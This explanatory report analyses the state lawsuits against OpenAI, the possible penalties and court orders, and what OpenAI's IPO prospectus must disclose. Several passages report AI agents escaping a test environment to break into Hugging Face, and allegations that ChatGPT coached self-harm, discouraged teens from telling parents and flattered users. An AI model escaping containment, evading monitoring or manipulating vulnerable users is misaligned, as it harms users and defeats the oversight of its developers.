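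PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counted ten claims in Florida's lawsuit, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability (which does not require proof of carelessness) and public nuisance. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits. According to *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the penalty applies to wilful violations, and Florida also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without verified parental consent. OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for minors and said its age-prediction tool gives people the more protective version when it is unsure, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

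Florida is also running a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people. The state's theory is that a person who gave the gunman the same answers would have faced charges for helping him. According to The Innovation Attorney, no American court has applied that theory to software.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona claims that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states want financial penalties and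 changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed to its existing protections and said it wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Their suits cover many of the same subjects as New York's subpoena. If some of them belong to the coalition, they sued without waiting for it.

California is investigating a different kind of harm, the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from a closed test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. That date is inferred from two sources. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he served it "yesterday", and Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported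 that he revealed it on Thursday, 1 October.

Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks later. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint claims unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

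OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had already promised in August to isolate its tests more tightly, give the models less internet access and increase monitoring. Pointing to other laboratories with the same problem is a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls, but a better argument against an order that would bind OpenAI alone.

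### Working out the penalties

California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the state has named two OpenAI defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group. One million proven violations by each would come to:

1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion

That is about 0.6 per cent of the $852 billion that investors valued OpenAI at in March. The same calculation for a single defendant shows that the maximum varies widely between states.

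| State | Maximum ordinary penalty per violation | One million violations | Share of $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $2,500 | $2.5 billion | 0.3% |
| New York | $5,000 | $5 billion | 0.6% |
| Florida | $10,000 | $10 billion | 1.2% |
| Colorado | $20,000 | $20 billion | 2.3% |

A $5 billion fine would equal 38 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. Comparing the fine with the company's valuation makes it look easier to afford than it is, because OpenAI cannot pay a fine with its valuation.

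The million is the least certain number in the calculation. Statutes often let the court decide what counts as one violation, and that decision can change the result a thousandfold. In California's case, the maximum for the two defendants would be $3.5 million if the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents involved in the attack. It could reach billions if the court instead counted every Californian who had read a misleading statement about safety.

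Judges also have discretion over the penalty per violation. California law requires them to consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and what the defendant can afford, and the US Constitution bars excessive fines. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge found about 275,000 violations in 2020 and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum. An appeals court cut the total from $344 million to $302 million. The New Mexico jury imposed the full $5,000 per violation on Meta, but it counted 75,000 violations, a small number for products that so many teenagers use.

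The maximum is mostly a bargaining tool in settlements. The Daily Signal's *Meta Pays $17,000,000,000 Over Harm to Kids on Social Media* called the multistate case a $1.4 trillion lawsuit. If that figure is right, the states settled for at most 1.2 per cent of it. They could never have collected the rest, which was about seven times Meta's annual revenue, and they might have lost at trial or spent years on appeals. They also wanted the product changed while today's children were still using it.

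Meta's maximum payment equals about 8.6 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The same share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $1.1 billion, or $2.3 billion if its second-quarter 2026 revenue is annualised. This is a rough guide at best, since penalties are supposed to reflect what a company did rather than what it earns. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round and could pay either sum, particularly over ten years. Private lawsuits would add to the cost. Meta's deal with the states left it facing claims from individuals and school districts, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

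### Why court orders could matter more

Unlike a fine, which is a known amount that a company pays once, an order to change a product can reduce revenue for years, and the company may not know by how much until it has complied. Under the judgment in Meta's case, teenagers lose access to most of Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent relaxes the limits. Meta must also hide "like" counts from teenagers and pay for an independent auditor. The time limits last at least five years, and most of the other obligations last ten.

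If OpenAI had to follow those terms, some would matter more than others. The company told Levy that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a two-hour limit would barely affect most of them. Age checks could be more expensive. Meta must treat users as teenagers, whatever age they give, if it has not assessed their age within 14 days of their opening an account. A similar rule for ChatGPT would put some adults into a restricted version until they proved their age, and some of them would go to a competitor instead. OpenAI already does a milder form of this voluntarily, but an order would prevent it from loosening the rule if it lost too many customers.

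Orders about engagement would change the product more. A court might require OpenAI to test each new model for sycophancy and hold back any that failed, or to stop using measures of user approval in training. Either could delay releases. The commercial effect is hard to predict because some people come back to a chatbot that flatters them, while others would pay for one that corrects them.

Limits on data would affect both OpenAI's models and its advertising business. According to Florida's complaint, ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations to improve the product. If OpenAI had to ask each person first, many would refuse or ignore the question, leaving it with less training data. A ban on using conversations to choose advertisements would make each advertisement less valuable. The Federal Trade Commission went further in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models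 it had built with users' pictures. If OpenAI had to delete a major model, it would have to repeat some of its most expensive work to replace it.

The most drastic request so far came from the eight states that sued in October. According to Newsroom America, citing Reuters, they asked the courts to stop OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are "aligned with human values". OpenAI's valuation depends heavily on future models, and Altman has treated self-improving AI as a factor in when the company lists. A judge would probably hesitate to grant the request, because a court order has to be clear enough for the defendant to know when it is complying, and there is no agreed test for whether a model meets that standard. California's demand for safer testing is easier to turn into an enforceable order. A court could, for example, require isolated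 systems and constant monitoring. Such an order could also slow OpenAI's research.

Meta's shares closed up about 1 per cent on the day of the settlement despite the restrictions, perhaps because the deal ended years of uncertainty and left its business with adult users mostly untouched. OpenAI could less easily absorb a setback, because it is losing money and its spending plans assume rapid growth.

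OpenAI would also suffer more if an order applied to it alone, because people can easily switch to another chatbot. Meta had the same worry about its rivals, so under its judgment the tightest limits on teenagers take effect only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable ones. The judgment also lists the kinds of new product that could be added to those three, and it excludes AI chatbots. OpenAI has repeatedly called for industry-wide rules, so it would probably ask for a similar arrangement, but the states would have to negotiate one with its competitors from scratch.

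## When does OpenAI have to tell investors about the investigation?

OpenAI does not have to tell the public anything about the investigation until it publishes its registration statement, which it can do as late as 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. If it followed Anthropic's timetable and listed in June 2027, the public would first read its account of the June 2026 subpoena in May 2027. But the law against securities fraud already applies to OpenAI's private share deals. Since the subpoena, the company has reportedly made two such deals, buying about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees and selling $15 billion of new shares.

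### From the first draft to the first trade

After a company confidentially submits a draft, SEC staff send comments, usually about four weeks later. They might ask the company to explain an accounting choice or say more about a lawsuit. The company replies by letter and submits an amended draft, and the exchange continues until the staff have no more questions. The staff check whether the draft gives investors enough information, but they don't judge whether the shares are worth buying.

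Outsiders cannot see any of this because the process is confidential. Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog on securities regulation, explains that the process was meant to let a company withhold sensitive information until it was almost ready to market its shares, and perhaps never disclose it if it dropped the offering.

The secrecy ends when the company files publicly. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company to confirm in a cover letter that it will do so at least 15 days before any roadshow, the series of meetings in which executives and bankers present the company to large investors. If there is no roadshow, the company must file publicly at least 15 days before the date it wants the SEC to clear the offering. The company cannot complete any sales without this clearance, called effectiveness. The company and its banks normally set the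 price around the time of clearance, and trading usually begins the next morning.

The company must also publish its first draft and every amended version, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. This should reveal when OpenAI submitted the original. Readers could also compare the versions to see when the subpoena first appeared and how the wording changed. The SEC's comment letters and the company's replies become public no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, according to BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements*. They would show whether SEC staff had pressed OpenAI to say more about the states' investigation. But if OpenAI abandons the offering, all of these documents can stay private, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*.

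### Why a company this large can file confidentially

OpenAI relies on a policy that SEC staff adopted in 2017, which offers confidential review to companies of any size. Some reports mistakenly cite a similar process that Congress created in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", which currently means those with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than ten times that.

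The 2012 law shields a small company's draft from freedom of information requests, but Wilson Sonsini warns that this protection does not extend to companies using the staff policy. It suggests that they request confidential treatment under a separate SEC procedure, Rule 83. A journalist could therefore ask the SEC for OpenAI's draft. The request would probably fail, because the freedom of information law exempts confidential business information, but OpenAI might have to argue that the exemption applies.

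SEC staff widened the 2017 policy in March 2025. The changes Grant Thornton lists mostly help companies that are already public, and they left the 15-day rule for IPOs in place. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger reform of share offerings. Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The SEC’s Proposal on Registered Offering Reform* that it might prove the most significant such reform in more than 20 years. Its main aim is to let more companies use Form S-3, a short registration form for companies that are already public. The SEC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026, so OpenAI would still follow the 2017 policy as widened in 2025. The rules could change before a listing in 2027.

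### What the four-day gap changes

If OpenAI's draft reached the SEC before 12 June, it could not have reported New York's subpoena, because New York had not yet served it. The draft could have covered earlier legal trouble, such as the private lawsuits over users' deaths and the attorneys general's letters of August and December 2025. It could also have covered Florida's suit of 1 June, unless OpenAI submitted the draft before then.

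The gap did not mislead any IPO investors, because a confidential draft does not offer shares to the public. OpenAI also would not have gained anything by rushing to submit the draft before the subpoena arrived, because its prospectus will have to be accurate when investors decide whether to buy, regardless of what the first draft contained.

No rule sets a deadline for updating a confidential draft. In practice, a company adds new events the next time it amends the document. OpenAI probably had that opportunity in July 2026, when the SEC's first comments would have been due, although it may have set the draft aside once it began leaning towards 2027. The important deadline is much later, when investors commit their money. By then, the company must have told them everything the law requires about the investigation.

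By December 2026, OpenAI had a lot to add to a draft from June:

- the New York subpoena
- the demand from 15 states for an explanation of the Hugging Face break-in
- the eight state lawsuits of 14 October
- California's subpoena and its lawsuit of 16 November

It would also need newer accounts, since the SEC limits how old the financial statements in a prospectus can be.

Updates become urgent once the roadshow starts. If the coalition sued OpenAI two days before pricing, the company would have to amend its filing or send investors a supplement before they agreed to buy, because a later correction couldn't inform their decision. It might also postpone the pricing to give them time to estimate what the lawsuit could cost.

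### Anthropic's timetable, applied to OpenAI

Anthropic, whose revenue is also far above the limit for emerging growth companies, completed the process in 2026. It announced its confidential submission on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, an offering of about $81 billion. Trading began on 19 November.

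The table applies the same intervals to an OpenAI listing on Thursday 10 June 2027, a date chosen only for illustration. OpenAI has not announced a date, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that a listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

| Step | Anthropic | Days before trading | OpenAI (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
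| Confidential submission | 1 June 2026 | 171 | By 8 June 2026 (actual) |
| Public filing | 26 October 2026 | 24 | 17 May 2027 |
| Earliest roadshow | 10 November 2026 | 9 | 1 June 2027 |
| Effectiveness and pricing | 18 November 2026 | 1 | 9 June 2027 |
| First day of trading | 19 November 2026 | 0 | 10 June 2027 |

Anthropic's papers stayed confidential for 147 days. The public then had 23 days to read them before the company set its price. The roadshow could not begin before 10 November, so it lasted little more than a week.

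On this schedule, OpenAI would publish its account of the subpoena 339 days after receiving it. Its draft would have been confidential for at least 343 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's. Investors would then have about three weeks to read a very long document that covers the New York investigation, nine state lawsuits over ChatGPT and California's case over the Hugging Face attack. Listing on 18 March instead would bring the public filing forward to 22 February. OpenAI could also publish earlier than it has to, which would give investors more time but expose its finances to competitors for longer.

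### What OpenAI may say in the meantime

OpenAI published its 8 June notice under Rule 135, which lets a company give the basic terms, timing and purpose of a planned offering but not describe its prospects or risks, including legal ones. OpenAI's remark that it expected a leak was unconventional, but it did not promote the shares.

The notice has to be short because a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and a confidential draft does not count as filed. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "gun jumping", a term that Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification Of Filer Status Categories* traces to Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933. The SEC may treat publicity that builds interest in the shares as an offer. It can delay the offering until the effect of the publicity wears off, or the company may have to include the remarks in its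 prospectus. Google added a Playboy interview with its founders to its prospectus in 2004 for this reason.

On the day of the notice, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the notice by publishing a long essay about automating AI research and providing everyone on Earth with a "personal AGI". InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) described the essay as "implicitly, an investor pitch" and its timing as unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI could answer that its executives have published essays like this for years, and that this one was about the future of AI rather than the company's shares. If SEC staff objected, they probably did so in comment letters that aren't public yet.

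A company in this position can still run its business and talk about it. SEC rules protect the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers and suppliers. That should cover most of what OpenAI said about its safeguards after the subpoena. An executive's prediction that the investigation will not affect the company's value would be much riskier, since the obvious audience for that remark is investors. Statements about revenue are harder to classify. According to Kitson, Brockman said at the November conference that most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers. Potential shareholders would find that useful, but technology executives routinely say such things.

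OpenAI may also approach large professional investors privately to find out whether they would buy, a practice known as testing the waters. A fund manager in one of those meetings could ask about the investigation months before the public filing. OpenAI would not have to hand over its draft, but its answer could not conflict with the registration statement. Large investors may therefore learn about the states' case earlier and in more detail than the public.

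### Share sales since the subpoena

The main federal ban on securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers private sales of shares as well as public ones. A company that sells shares privately does not have to publish a prospectus, but it must not lie about material facts or leave them out if the omission would make its other statements misleading. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. OpenAI has done at least two large deals since 12 June.

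#### The August buyback

The first deal, reported in August, let current and former employees sell about $7 billion of stock at the March valuation of $852 billion. In earlier sales OpenAI had invited outside investors to buy the shares, but this time it bought them itself, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Longport's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* reported that OpenAI had planned the sale as early as March, so it was not a reaction to the subpoena.

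A company that buys its own shares knows more about them than the sellers do, so it generally has to tell them any important information it is holding back, or refrain from buying. OpenAI's employees could have been hurt by selling without knowing good news, such as rapid growth or talks with investors about a higher price. The subpoena is a weaker example of what they needed to know, because hiding bad news would have meant that OpenAI paid them too much.

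In September, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and the November deal valued it at $1.25 trillion, about 47 per cent more than the valuation at which employees sold in August. The gain per share was probably a little smaller, because OpenAI had issued new shares. The increase does not show that OpenAI hid anything. A company can change its plans in a month, and employees may have preferred cash in August to a possible gain later. They would have a complaint if, while they were deciding whether to sell, OpenAI was discussing the higher valuation with investors and did not tell them.

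In a similar case in 2011, the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private skincare company, alleging that it bought back employees' shares at a low price while hiding that outside investors had valued the company much more highly. GlaxoSmithKline later bought the company for several times what those employees had received per share.

#### The November fundraising

In the second deal, OpenAI was the seller, so bad news about the states' investigation mattered more. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported that the company completed an $11 billion first instalment on 6 November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC report that the total had reached $15 billion by 12 November. OpenAI was still raising money at the start of December and hoped for up to $20 billion. It had wanted about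 $30 billion at a higher valuation, but cut its target when, according to EconoTimes, investors showed less interest than it expected. AI stocks had also been falling.

The buyers already knew that New York had served a subpoena, because it had been in the news for months, so a failure to repeat that would probably not have misled them. They would have learned more from what the public had not seen:

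- the detailed requests in the subpoena
- the most damaging documents OpenAI had found or handed over
- any settlement talks, and how much the states wanted
- any agreement with a state to pause the deadline for suing

OpenAI did not necessarily have to volunteer all of this. But telling buyers that the inquiry was routine while discussing a multibillion-dollar settlement would have been a misleading half-truth, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so.

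California's lawsuit creates a timing problem like the one in June, but this time investors were paying for shares. The state sued on 16 November, ten days after the first $11 billion arrived and while the fundraising was still open. The earliest buyers had paid before the suit was filed, but OpenAI could have told them about the 30 September subpoena and any warning from the state that it would sue. Anyone who bought after 16 November was entitled to more current information, because assurances OpenAI had given a few weeks earlier might no longer have been true.

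Large investors can partly protect themselves by asking for documents and insisting on written promises about legal disputes before they pay. The first instalment of OpenAI's new funding came from firms including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). Large investors also get information the public does not. In February, for example, OpenAI told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, as Ghaffary and Lipschultz reported.

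OpenAI is also seeking money from individuals, who have much less bargaining power. 金融界 reported that the company was working with banks to raise money from wealthy people and small investors. It had already sold about $3 billion of shares to clients of three large banks as part of the March fundraising, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), and announced that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest would soon hold its stock. A bank's client usually has to rely on the offering documents that the bank passes on. Someone who buys one of the ARK funds may indirectly own a small piece of OpenAI without having received anything from the company about the states' investigation.

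## What must OpenAI's prospectus say about the investigation?

If the investigation is still open when OpenAI lists, its prospectus will almost certainly have to mention it. The obligation would come from several rules that together require OpenAI to explain the material risks to its business, describe the important lawsuits against it, and avoid statements that mislead because they are incomplete. No rule requires a company to report an investigation simply because one exists.

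The Next Web wrote in June that an investigation of this scale "will need to be disclosed" in the prospectus. That was a good prediction, but if OpenAI had gone public that month, its lawyers could reasonably have argued that the section on legal proceedings did not have to mention the subpoena. That argument matters less now that ten states have sued.

Most of the relevant requirements are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the non-financial parts of company filings. Three of its items bear on the investigation.

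### Item 103 and pending proceedings

Item 103 covers material pending legal proceedings, other than routine litigation that is part of a company's business. For each proceeding, the company must name the court and the main parties, and state when it began, the alleged facts and what the other side wants. The item also covers proceedings "known to be contemplated by governmental authorities", according to the text on FindLaw.

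An investigation may not count as a pending legal proceeding under Item 103. When a state has only served a subpoena, there is usually no case before a court, so the company could not supply most of the details that Item 103 calls for. *Are Public Companies Required to Disclose Government Investigations?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) describes a case in which the court dismissed a claim under Item 103 because state investigations "were not pending legal proceedings". Leading commentators had reached the same view more than 20 years earlier.

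A federal trial judge in Manhattan explained the reasoning more fully in a case against Goldman Sachs (Crotty, 2012, *Richman v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc*). In August 2008 the SEC subpoenaed the bank over Abacus, a complex mortgage investment. Goldman had sold it without telling buyers that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. The bank disclosed in its filings that government agencies had asked for information about such products and that it was cooperating. In July 2009 the SEC sent it a Wells notice, a letter warning that enforcement staff intend to recommend charges. Goldman did not disclose the notice. Its shares fell about 13 per cent when the SEC sued in April 2010, and shareholders accused the bank of hiding the notice.

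Crotty dismissed that part of their case. He accepted that an investigation becomes a pending proceeding only once the authority makes known that it is contemplating a lawsuit or charges. Even a Wells notice did not meet that test, because it conveys a staff recommendation that the SEC's commissioners can reject. The SEC never sued one Goldman employee who had received a notice over Abacus. Crotty held that Goldman would have had to disclose the matter once litigation was "apparent and substantially certain to occur".

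New York's subpoena in June 2026 came at a much earlier stage than a Wells notice, so on this reasoning Item 103 did not cover it. But OpenAI should be careful about relying on the case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Is There a Duty to Disclose an SEC Wells Notice?* (2012) points out that one district judge's view does not bind courts elsewhere. The law firm also thought the outcome did not depend on Goldman's earlier, general disclosure, but Crotty counted that disclosure in the bank's favour, so his ruling is poor support for saying nothing. He was also applying the fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, to a company that was already public, whereas investors in an IPO can also sue under a stricter law.

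Section 349 of New York's General Business Law generally requires the state attorney general to notify a company, and give it five business days to respond, before asking a court to stop a deceptive practice. If OpenAI received such a notice, it could hardly claim that it knew of no contemplated proceeding.

Item 103 also has a size threshold, but OpenAI could not safely use it to leave out the states' claims. A company can generally omit a claim for damages worth no more than 10 per cent of its current assets, meaning cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. For a company with $100 billion of current assets (an invented figure), that would be $10 billion, more than the states are likely to get in a settlement. However, Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Disclosing Government Investigation During Securities Offering* (2020) notes that a company must add together cases that raise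 largely the same issues. The threshold also applies only to cases that are mainly about damages, and the states are seeking penalties and changes to ChatGPT as well.

The lawsuits by Florida, California, and the eight states that sued in October are all pending, and OpenAI will have to describe those that are material. It would be hard to describe them properly without mentioning that New York and other states are investigating many of the same subjects.

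### Items 105 and 303: risks and known uncertainties

Item 105, which governs risk factors, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky and to explain concisely how each one affects the company or the shares. This requirement applies whether or not anyone has filed a lawsuit. An inquiry that could lead to large penalties or force OpenAI to redesign its main product easily qualifies, so Item 105 is the most likely source of an obligation to discuss the subpoena itself.

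Investors may still have trouble finding the passage. When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, its commissioners expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night", according to the agency's current chairman (Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). Risk factors are now, on average, among the longest sections of an annual report. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary when they exceed fifteen pages, and many companies added one without shortening the text. But Item 105 requires companies to put generic risks at the end, under their own heading, so an investigation into ChatGPT, which is specific to OpenAI, should come earlier.

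In the section covered by Item 303, managers explain the company's financial results. They must discuss known events and uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to make past figures a poor guide to future ones, as BCLP's *SEC Simplifies MD&A and Related Financial Disclosure Requirements* explains. Deloitte's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)* adds that the section should help readers judge how large and certain the company's cash flows are.

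OpenAI might have to discuss any changes it has already made under pressure. If stricter age checks had reduced teenagers' use of ChatGPT, or the company had postponed an advertising product because of the states' questions, the effect on revenue could be a known trend even without a court order.

The possible effects of an unfinished investigation are harder to judge. Under long-standing SEC guidance, managers first ask whether an uncertain event is likely to happen. If they can't tell, they must assume that it will, and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely. OpenAI therefore cannot leave the investigation out of this section just because nobody knows how it will end.

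### Have the rules changed?

The SEC does not appear to have changed any of the three items in 2025 or 2026. It last rewrote Item 303 in a rule published in the Federal Register as *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021). But the agency wants to reduce disclosure, so the wording could change before OpenAI lists.

Early in 2026, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K, with comments due by 13 April (Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The SEC was still considering those wider changes in July, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026). In his speech about risk factors, Atkins suggested publishing a standard list of risks that most companies share, which each company could refer to instead of writing its own. He also suggested protecting companies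 from some fraud claims if they fail to mention how they might be affected by widely publicised events that would affect most companies. Both ideas cover only risks common to most companies, so neither would help OpenAI much with an investigation into how its chatbot treats children.

A formal proposal from May would affect OpenAI more. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would amend Item 303 so that more companies could discuss two years of results instead of three. It does not list amendments to Items 103 or 105, but it would let a company of any size omit risk factors from its annual and quarterly reports until it had been public for at least 60 months. The exemption does not mention Form S-1, so OpenAI would still need risk factors in its prospectus, though it might not have to publish another full set for five years.

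In November the SEC proposed rules on executive pay that would not change any of the three items. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) states that existing disclosure requirements remain in effect.

### What makes a fact material

All three items depend on materiality, and the legal test comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), shareholders complained that a document asking them to approve a takeover had left out facts about the buyer's influence over their company. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder who is choosing how to vote. The fact would have to significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, that a shareholder "might" find the fact important, because companies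 afraid of being sued would then bury readers in trivia.

News reports have already made New York's subpoena part of the "total mix" of information available to investors, so they would learn little from the prospectus unless it added to those reports. But OpenAI would be unwise to rely on the press to fill gaps in its prospectus, because journalists have not established which states are involved.

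The second case, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. The company argued that talks were immaterial until both sides agreed on the deal's price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh both the probability of an event and the size of its effect, in light of the company's activity as a whole, so even a small chance of a very large loss can be material.

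### A calculation with invented numbers

The table below shows how this weighing might work for the investigation. Every probability and cost in it is invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states close the inquiry | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| OpenAI settles early | 50% | $1 billion | $0.50 billion |
| The states sue and OpenAI settles later | 15% | $5 billion | $0.75 billion |
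| OpenAI loses at trial | 5% | $10 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Expected cost | 100% | | $1.75 billion |

The expected cost is 0.14 per cent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation in November 2026, or 14 cents on a $100 share. Few people would change their minds about buying for 14 cents. But the same sum is 13 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion. A company could call the investigation immaterial by comparing the cost with its valuation, and critics would respond by comparing it with revenue.

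Both comparisons leave out what the states might do to the product. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that court orders make ChatGPT less attractive and reduce the company's value by 8 per cent:

0.10 × 0.08 × $1.25 trillion = $10 billion

That is nearly six times the expected cost of the payments. Damage to OpenAI's reputation could add more. If there were a 5 per cent chance that embarrassing internal documents came out and drove away enough business customers to reduce its value by 4 per cent, the expected cost would be another $2.5 billion. The total of $14.25 billion is about eight times what the table shows. (Adding the figures like this is rough, because the same customers might leave for both reasons.)

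An average also does not show the worst case. If OpenAI lost at trial and the court also imposed the damaging orders, OpenAI would pay $10 billion and lose another $100 billion in value, nearly 9 per cent of the company. A cautious investor would want to know about that outcome even if it were unlikely.

The Court in *Basic* did not set a number above which a risk becomes material. In 1999, SEC staff warned companies not to rely on a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent alone when deciding whether an error in their accounts matters, but to consider the circumstances too, including whether the error affects compliance with regulation. The same caution makes sense here, because an investigation into whether OpenAI misled people about safety could matter to investors partly by affecting whether they can trust the company's other statements.

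### What the accounts must show

The prospectus will contain audited accounts, which have their own rule for possible losses, ASC 450-20. This American accounting standard sorts such losses, called contingencies, by likelihood. *Corporate Litigation Reporting Obligations* (Stern, Rugani and Fine, 2021) covers this rule alongside the three Regulation S-K items.

| Likelihood of loss | What the company does |
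|---|---|
| Probable, meaning likely to happen | Records the loss if it can reasonably estimate the amount |
| Reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely | Describes it in the notes, with an estimate or a statement that it cannot make one |
| Remote, meaning the chance is slight | Usually does neither |

If a loss is probable but the company can't estimate it, the company describes it in the notes instead of recording an amount.

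An early-stage subpoena usually belongs in the middle row or below it. In June 2026, New York had asked OpenAI for documents but had not publicly demanded money. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that a loss was possible but that it had no basis for an estimate. If the matter was material, the accounts would then include a short note without a figure. If OpenAI's lawyers thought the chance of a loss was slight, the accounts could have left out the subpoena.

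A company can generally leave a claim that nobody has made yet out of its accounts if the potential claimant has shown no sign of knowing about it, unless a claim is probable. OpenAI would find it harder to rely on this more lenient rule because the states obviously know about their potential claims. According to the standard, private claims also often follow when a government agency has begun enforcement proceedings or is likely to, so OpenAI has to consider those at the same time.

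What OpenAI has to report would change quickly once settlement talks became serious. Accountants generally treat a company's offer to settle as evidence that a loss is probable, and the amount offered as the least it will pay. Suppose OpenAI offered $800 million and its lawyers thought the final figure could be as high as $2 billion, with no amount in that range more likely than the others. It would record $800 million and disclose that it might lose up to $1.2 billion more. It might combine these figures with those from other cases so that the states couldn't see how much it had set aside for them.

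This rule covers losses such as penalties and damages, but not revenue that OpenAI might lose if it had to change ChatGPT. The accounts could therefore omit what may be the investigation's largest cost, which the company would have to address under Items 105 and 303 instead.

### Half-truths and risks that have already happened

A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court used the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. Of the two, Rule 10b-5 bans only half-truths, but the law on registration statements also covers the omission of facts that the company was required to include.

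*Noto v. 22nd Century* (2022) applied this to an investigation. 22nd Century, which develops low-nicotine tobacco, had told investors about serious weaknesses in its financial controls and later announced that it had fixed them. It did not mention that the SEC was investigating those weaknesses. A federal appeals court in New York allowed the shareholders' claim over this omission to proceed, because knowing about the investigation would have affected how serious investors thought the weaknesses were. The company had a duty to disclose the investigation because of what it had chosen to say about its controls.

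OpenAI could easily make the same mistake. Its prospectus will probably describe ChatGPT's age prediction and protections for teenagers, since these are selling points and address an obvious worry. If the prospectus described them without mentioning that states were investigating how the company treats minors, a shareholder could make much the same argument as in *Noto*. The argument would be weaker for New York's inquiry, because OpenAI's investors will have read about it, whereas 22nd Century's investors did not know about the SEC's inquiry. It would be stronger for anything the states had told OpenAI in private.

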